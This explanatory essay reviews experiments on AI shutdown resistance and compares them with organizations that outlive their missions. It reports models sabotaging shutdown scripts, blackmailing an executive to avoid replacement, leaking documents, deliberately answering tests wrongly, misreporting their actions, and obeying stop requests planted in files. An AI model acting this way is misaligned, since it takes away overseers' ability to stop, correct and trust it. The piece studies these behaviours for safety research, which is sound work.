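Under these designs, somebody still has to judge whether the work should continue. Texas legislators rely partly on an agency's own reports and on testimony from the people it licenses. An operator deciding whether to extend an AI agent's budget will often rely on the agent's own account of what it has done and what remains. An agent that wanted to continue could list further problems worth solving, much as the leaders of the March of Dimes did. Users might also ask for an extension, as they did for GPT-4o.

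In Texas, separate staff investigate each agency before legislators hear from its supporters. AI developers could do something similar by keeping records that the agent cannot edit and giving them to a reviewer with no stake in the result. Using a second AI system as the reviewer would be cheaper, but it might share the first one's tendencies, especially if both were copies of the same model.

AI developers, unlike legislators, can try to train an AI system never to want an extension, which would remove the pressure on whoever decides whether to grant one. A legislature can offer officials severance pay or a job elsewhere, but it cannot make them stop caring about the agency they have worked for. Rosenwald could pick trustees who shared his views, but he had to hope that those views would last. Checking that an AI system's training worked is harder than attempting it, since a reward-seeking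 system might accept shutdown only when it expected to be graded.

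## Whether AI systems resist shutdown in experiments

Since 2025, researchers have given AI models simulated jobs, told them they are about to be shut down, and recorded what they do. Many models have shown *shutdown resistance*, behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the shutdown. The instrumental argument predicts resistance while a model still has work to do, so only resistance after the work is finished would resemble an organization outliving its mission.

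### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran the best-known tests. A model answered a series of maths questions, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it bypassed the script and answered more questions.

In the first trials, Chin reports, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to accept shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Palisade later tested 13 models. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A request to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the request added that models should comply even if it interfered with the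 task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time.

Accounts conflict on how often Grok 4 resisted shutdown under Palisade's strongest instruction, which stated that shutdown took priority over everything else. Thorstad writes that the instruction reduced the rate to 2%, while Chin puts it at about 90%. They may be describing different versions of the test, since *SurvAIval* notes that the position of the instruction in the prompt changed how often models sabotaged the shutdown. A small replication posted by BlueDot found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs with OpenAI's o4-mini, although the prompt told the model to allow shutdown even if its task was incomplete.

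Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* raised the possibility that models were developing a "survival drive". The title of Palisade's paper gives a narrower explanation, attributing the resistance to incomplete tasks. Models that already resisted did so somewhat more when they were told that they would never run again. This increase could reflect concern for survival, but it could also come from a goal of finishing the maths problems, because nobody could restart the model to finish them after a permanent shutdown.

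### Shutdown after the task

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, describes a similar test that includes a condition directly relevant to finished goals. The researchers mainly used the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did. A model failed if it did anything other than immediately run the command that triggered the shutdown, such as first trying to submit its answers early.

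| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Task unfinished, no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Task unfinished, told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Task unfinished, told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Answers already submitted, priorities not clarified | 100% |

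The last row most closely resembles the March of Dimes's situation after the vaccine. With unclear priorities, the model often failed to comply while it still had answers to submit, but it complied in all 1,000 runs once it had submitted them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs after finishing. These results can't rule out rare exceptions. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000.

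This is good evidence that these three models had no strong goal of surviving for its own sake, at least in this setting. It does not explain why they resisted earlier, because submitting the answers removed both the model's instrumental reason to keep running and the conflict between an instruction to solve problems and an instruction to shut down.

The finished condition was also an easy test. The researchers threatened to wipe the model only in runs where the task was unfinished. The task was short, the model received a direct instruction, and it had nothing else to work on, whereas O'Connor had thousands of chapters, a fundraising campaign and 16 other problems to choose from.

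### Models facing replacement

In the other main test of 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email and an ordinary business task. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80%.

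The researchers also tested the threat of replacement separately from a conflict over goals. VentureBeat reports that all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's new direction conflicted with their goals, even without a threat of replacement. The leaks made without that threat could not have been attempts to survive. Some models also chose blackmail in a version with no conflict over goals, where the planned replacement was a better model with the same objectives.

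That version is hard to explain on the instrumental account, because the goal should do better if a more capable successor takes over pursuing it. But several models wrote that they distrusted the successor, and a model that doubts its successor's commitment to the goal has an instrumental reason to stay, as Omohundro argued about copies. Others wrote that "self-preservation is critical", which could describe either a final goal or a means. Still others argued that keeping them was in the company's best interest, much as O'Connor defended keeping his foundation open.

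These models all still had ongoing work to do, and nobody had told them that the company no longer needed it done.

Newer Claude models resort to blackmail much less often on this test, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to current models. Chin reports that in 2026 Anthropic cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that more recent models have rates at or near zero.

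### How often newer models preserve themselves

*SurvAIval*, from November 2026, covers newer models and many more situations. It defines self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse an agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason, and makes no claim about the agent's intent. The definition excludes checking the facts or trying a legitimate smaller fix first, refusing to take part in the scenario at all, and doing poor work across the whole task.

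In each of the 142 scenarios, a simulated person brings a problem to an agent that can use software tools. The agent discovers that solving the problem will have consequences for itself, and the person leaves the decision to it. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report that its own dose checks are faulty, and the report will get it deactivated. An AI judge rates the agent's behaviour from 0 (complying promptly) to 3 (defeating or refusing the outcome), and anything above 0 counts as self-preservation. Fixed rules then check the record of the agent's actions for the necessary step.

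Agents preserved themselves in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the necessary step never happened. The self-preservation rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, 61%, and its Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest.

Some of this behaviour is fairly benign. In 43% of its self-preservation cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person, which the benchmark counts as delay because the person had already delegated it. Many operators would want an agent to do that. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour is more worrying, because it acted covertly in 55% of its cases, for instance by misreporting what it had done. Across all models, agents' statements matched their actions in only 43% of these cases.

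None of the scenarios tests an agent whose task is complete. The closest comparison is between scenarios where the work depends on the agent and variants where it doesn't. In 12 base scenarios, the fallback had only about a 30% chance of covering the work without the agent. In the variants, the work was already covered, for example by a manual routine that staff had rehearsed. The researchers also tested variants in which the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion.

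| | Any self-preservation | Agent cites the task | Agent cites its own fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base scenarios | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Work covered without the agent | 22% | 6% | 10% |
| Restriction instead of deletion | 21% | 12% | 3% |

When the work no longer depended on them, agents were half as likely to defend themselves by citing the task, but just as likely to cite their own fate. Those that kept citing their own fate resemble an organization that stays open when others can do its work. But the work was still going on, and the agents still faced deletion.

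An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so the researchers also compared scenarios that differed only in who would face the consequences. In one, an agent took a short knowledge test and deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score changed nothing. A drive to finish the assigned task explains this result poorly, because the agent protected itself by doing the task badly.

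Other comparisons are evidence against agents having a special concern for themselves. Agents protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut in 64% of episodes and themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. A coding agent asked to delete its own memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

### Interrupting ordinary work

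Models fail to stop much less often when the request interrupts routine coding. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of coding agents at work and asked seven models to respond. They tested each model on 150 tasks, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for 63,000 tests in total. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

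Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved itself in 64% of episodes in *SurvAIval* but failed to stop in at most 1.1% of the tests in each of these three sets. *SurvAIval* tells the agent what it stands to lose, lets it decide what to do, and counts protests even if the agent then complies, whereas Biyani and colleagues mostly gave direct orders. Neither figure measures the model's general tendency to resist shutdown.

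The signature also made a large difference. The table shows how often models failed to stop on command-line tasks, with and without a way to check the request. The last column shows how often models with no way to check wrongly obeyed a request that the researchers had planted in a file or search result.

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed planted request |
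|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop, but it always stopped on the same tasks when it could check the signature. It also ignored nearly all the planted requests. Much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was giving the order.

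All of the tasks were unfinished, but one kind of message removed the reason to finish by telling the model that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes. In all three sets of tasks, models kept going less often after this message than after any other. On the developers' sessions, they kept going 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% after a plain order to stop, although the cancellation message contained no explicit order to stop. This fits the instrumental account, but cancelling a task is different from completing it, and the messages also differed in other ways.

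Models were not reliably easier to stop near the end of a task. On one benchmark, the failure rate rose from 0.3% at the start to 1.2% near the end, and more models explained that they had nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, the rate peaked around the middle and then fell. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed shutting down because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it.

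### Competing explanations

There is strong evidence for conflicting instructions as an explanation of shutdown resistance in Palisade's setting. A model instructed both to solve problems and to allow a shutdown has to infer which matters more, and most models complied when the prompt specified this. Google DeepMind found its own clarified instructions more effective than Palisade's. Its instructions also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown.

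Unclear instructions do not explain all of the failures to stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of them came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of those models may still have inferred that the operator would want the work finished or saved first.

Role-play is another possible explanation. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply at once in Google DeepMind's test, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among failures where Gemini had been told in advance to allow shutdown. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice warns players that taking the key will end the game early. Players might reasonably assume that the puzzle was to get around the warning.

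Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models protected other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models could be imitating human concern for others or showing a general aversion to harming other agents. A model's wish to survive would not by itself explain why it protected others.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave worse when they think a scenario is unreal. In Lynch and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. That difference is hard to explain if the model was only playing a game. In *SurvAIval*, however, Kimi K3's reasoning called the situation a probable test in 95% of the episodes examined, and it still preserved itself in 29%. Self-preservation became slightly less common when the consequences were described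 more dramatically, whereas imitation of science fiction should make it more common. A model that is only playing a role can still do real damage if it has access to real tools.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Lynch and colleagues' test for making harmful action the only way a model could preserve its goal. The models may therefore have been solving the problem they were given instead of trying to survive. The review also notes that models sometimes reasoned about organizational value, not about any interest of their own. The wording of the prompt may also have influenced them. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, reports a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line, which referred to the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals.

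This criticism applies less to the coding interruptions, where models had a simple way to stop and no secret to exploit. A learned drive to finish tasks is a more plausible explanation there. Palisade suggested that training on maths and coding may reward models for getting round obstacles, since they often score well by reaching the right answer. In 77% of the failures to stop in the tests without a signature, the models carried on without formally refusing or postponing. Some models were warned that they had nearly used up their budget and ordered to stop, and treated this as a reason to work faster.

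An agent might resist shutdown because it has a drive to finish tasks, or because it reasons that it must survive to finish them. In both cases, its resistance should end when the work does. But the second kind of agent would also protect itself before anyone asked it to stop, if it foresaw a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. Biyani and colleagues could not test for this because their agents had no way to influence whether a shutdown request arrived.

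### The missing comparison

Only Google DeepMind's experiment compares shutdown before and after a task is complete, and it used models from 2025. *SurvAIval* and *ShutdownMod* each include something close to a finished task, but neither includes a task that is actually finished.

A better experiment would vary two things independently. The first is whether the person who set the task has accepted the finished work. Acceptance would leave the agent little doubt that it had succeeded. The second is whether shutdown means a pause or permanent deletion. Earlier studies disagree about how much a threat of deletion matters, perhaps because they used different tasks and models. The instructions, the tools and the wording of the shutdown request would stay the same throughout. If deletion is the threat, the explanations predict:

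| Explanation | Work unfinished | Work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to complete the task | Resists | Complies |
| Unsure which instruction has priority | Sometimes resists | Complies |
| Acts the part of a threatened machine | Resists | Resists |
| Values survival for its own sake | Resists | Resists |

Researchers could distinguish between the last two rows by running the same test as a dull administrative procedure, with nothing in the prompt to suggest a story. A model that valued survival should still resist, while one acting a part should mostly comply. The experiment would need many runs because the effect could be small. If a model resisted in 1% of runs after finishing, researchers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it resist at least once.

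The agent should also have something to gain by continuing to run. An unused budget and permission to suggest new projects would make it more like a charity that has money and volunteers but no disease left to fight.

### Whether the results still matter

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons for not inferring much about catastrophic risk from Palisade's results. The task involved no serious harm. The results came from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models. Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in the three models it tested by clarifying the instructions further.

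A commenter on Google DeepMind's post replied that the results were exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the models recognized that shutdown would stop them from finishing their tasks, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can prohibit one kind of resistance, but they cannot list every harmful act that might help with a task. The commenter expected instrumental reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Such reasoning could also recur without any lasting wish to survive, because a model could conclude in each new session that staying on was useful.

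One of the researchers answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model pursues only the goals it receives in each session, developers can also tell it that accepting shutdown always comes first, and current models seem to obey. A model with a long-term goal of its own might not obey. The disagreement is partly about how well such instructions will work on more capable systems, and tests of 2025 models cannot settle that question.

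Google DeepMind also accepts that accidents remain a real risk even if its explanation is right. An agent that keeps running because it has misunderstood its instructions can do as much harm as one that is trying to preserve itself. Operators cannot foresee every situation, and small differences in wording greatly changed the models' behaviour.

Uuk and colleagues rate self-preservation as "weakly plausible", based on two studies of models released by mid-2025. The rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean that the risk is unlikely. The evidence was weak because the scenarios were artificial and the prompts gave the models goals, not because the studies had looked for self-preservation and failed to find it. Neither study tested less visible forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources well before any shutdown. Since a loss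 of control might be irreversible, Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence is a reason to run better tests.
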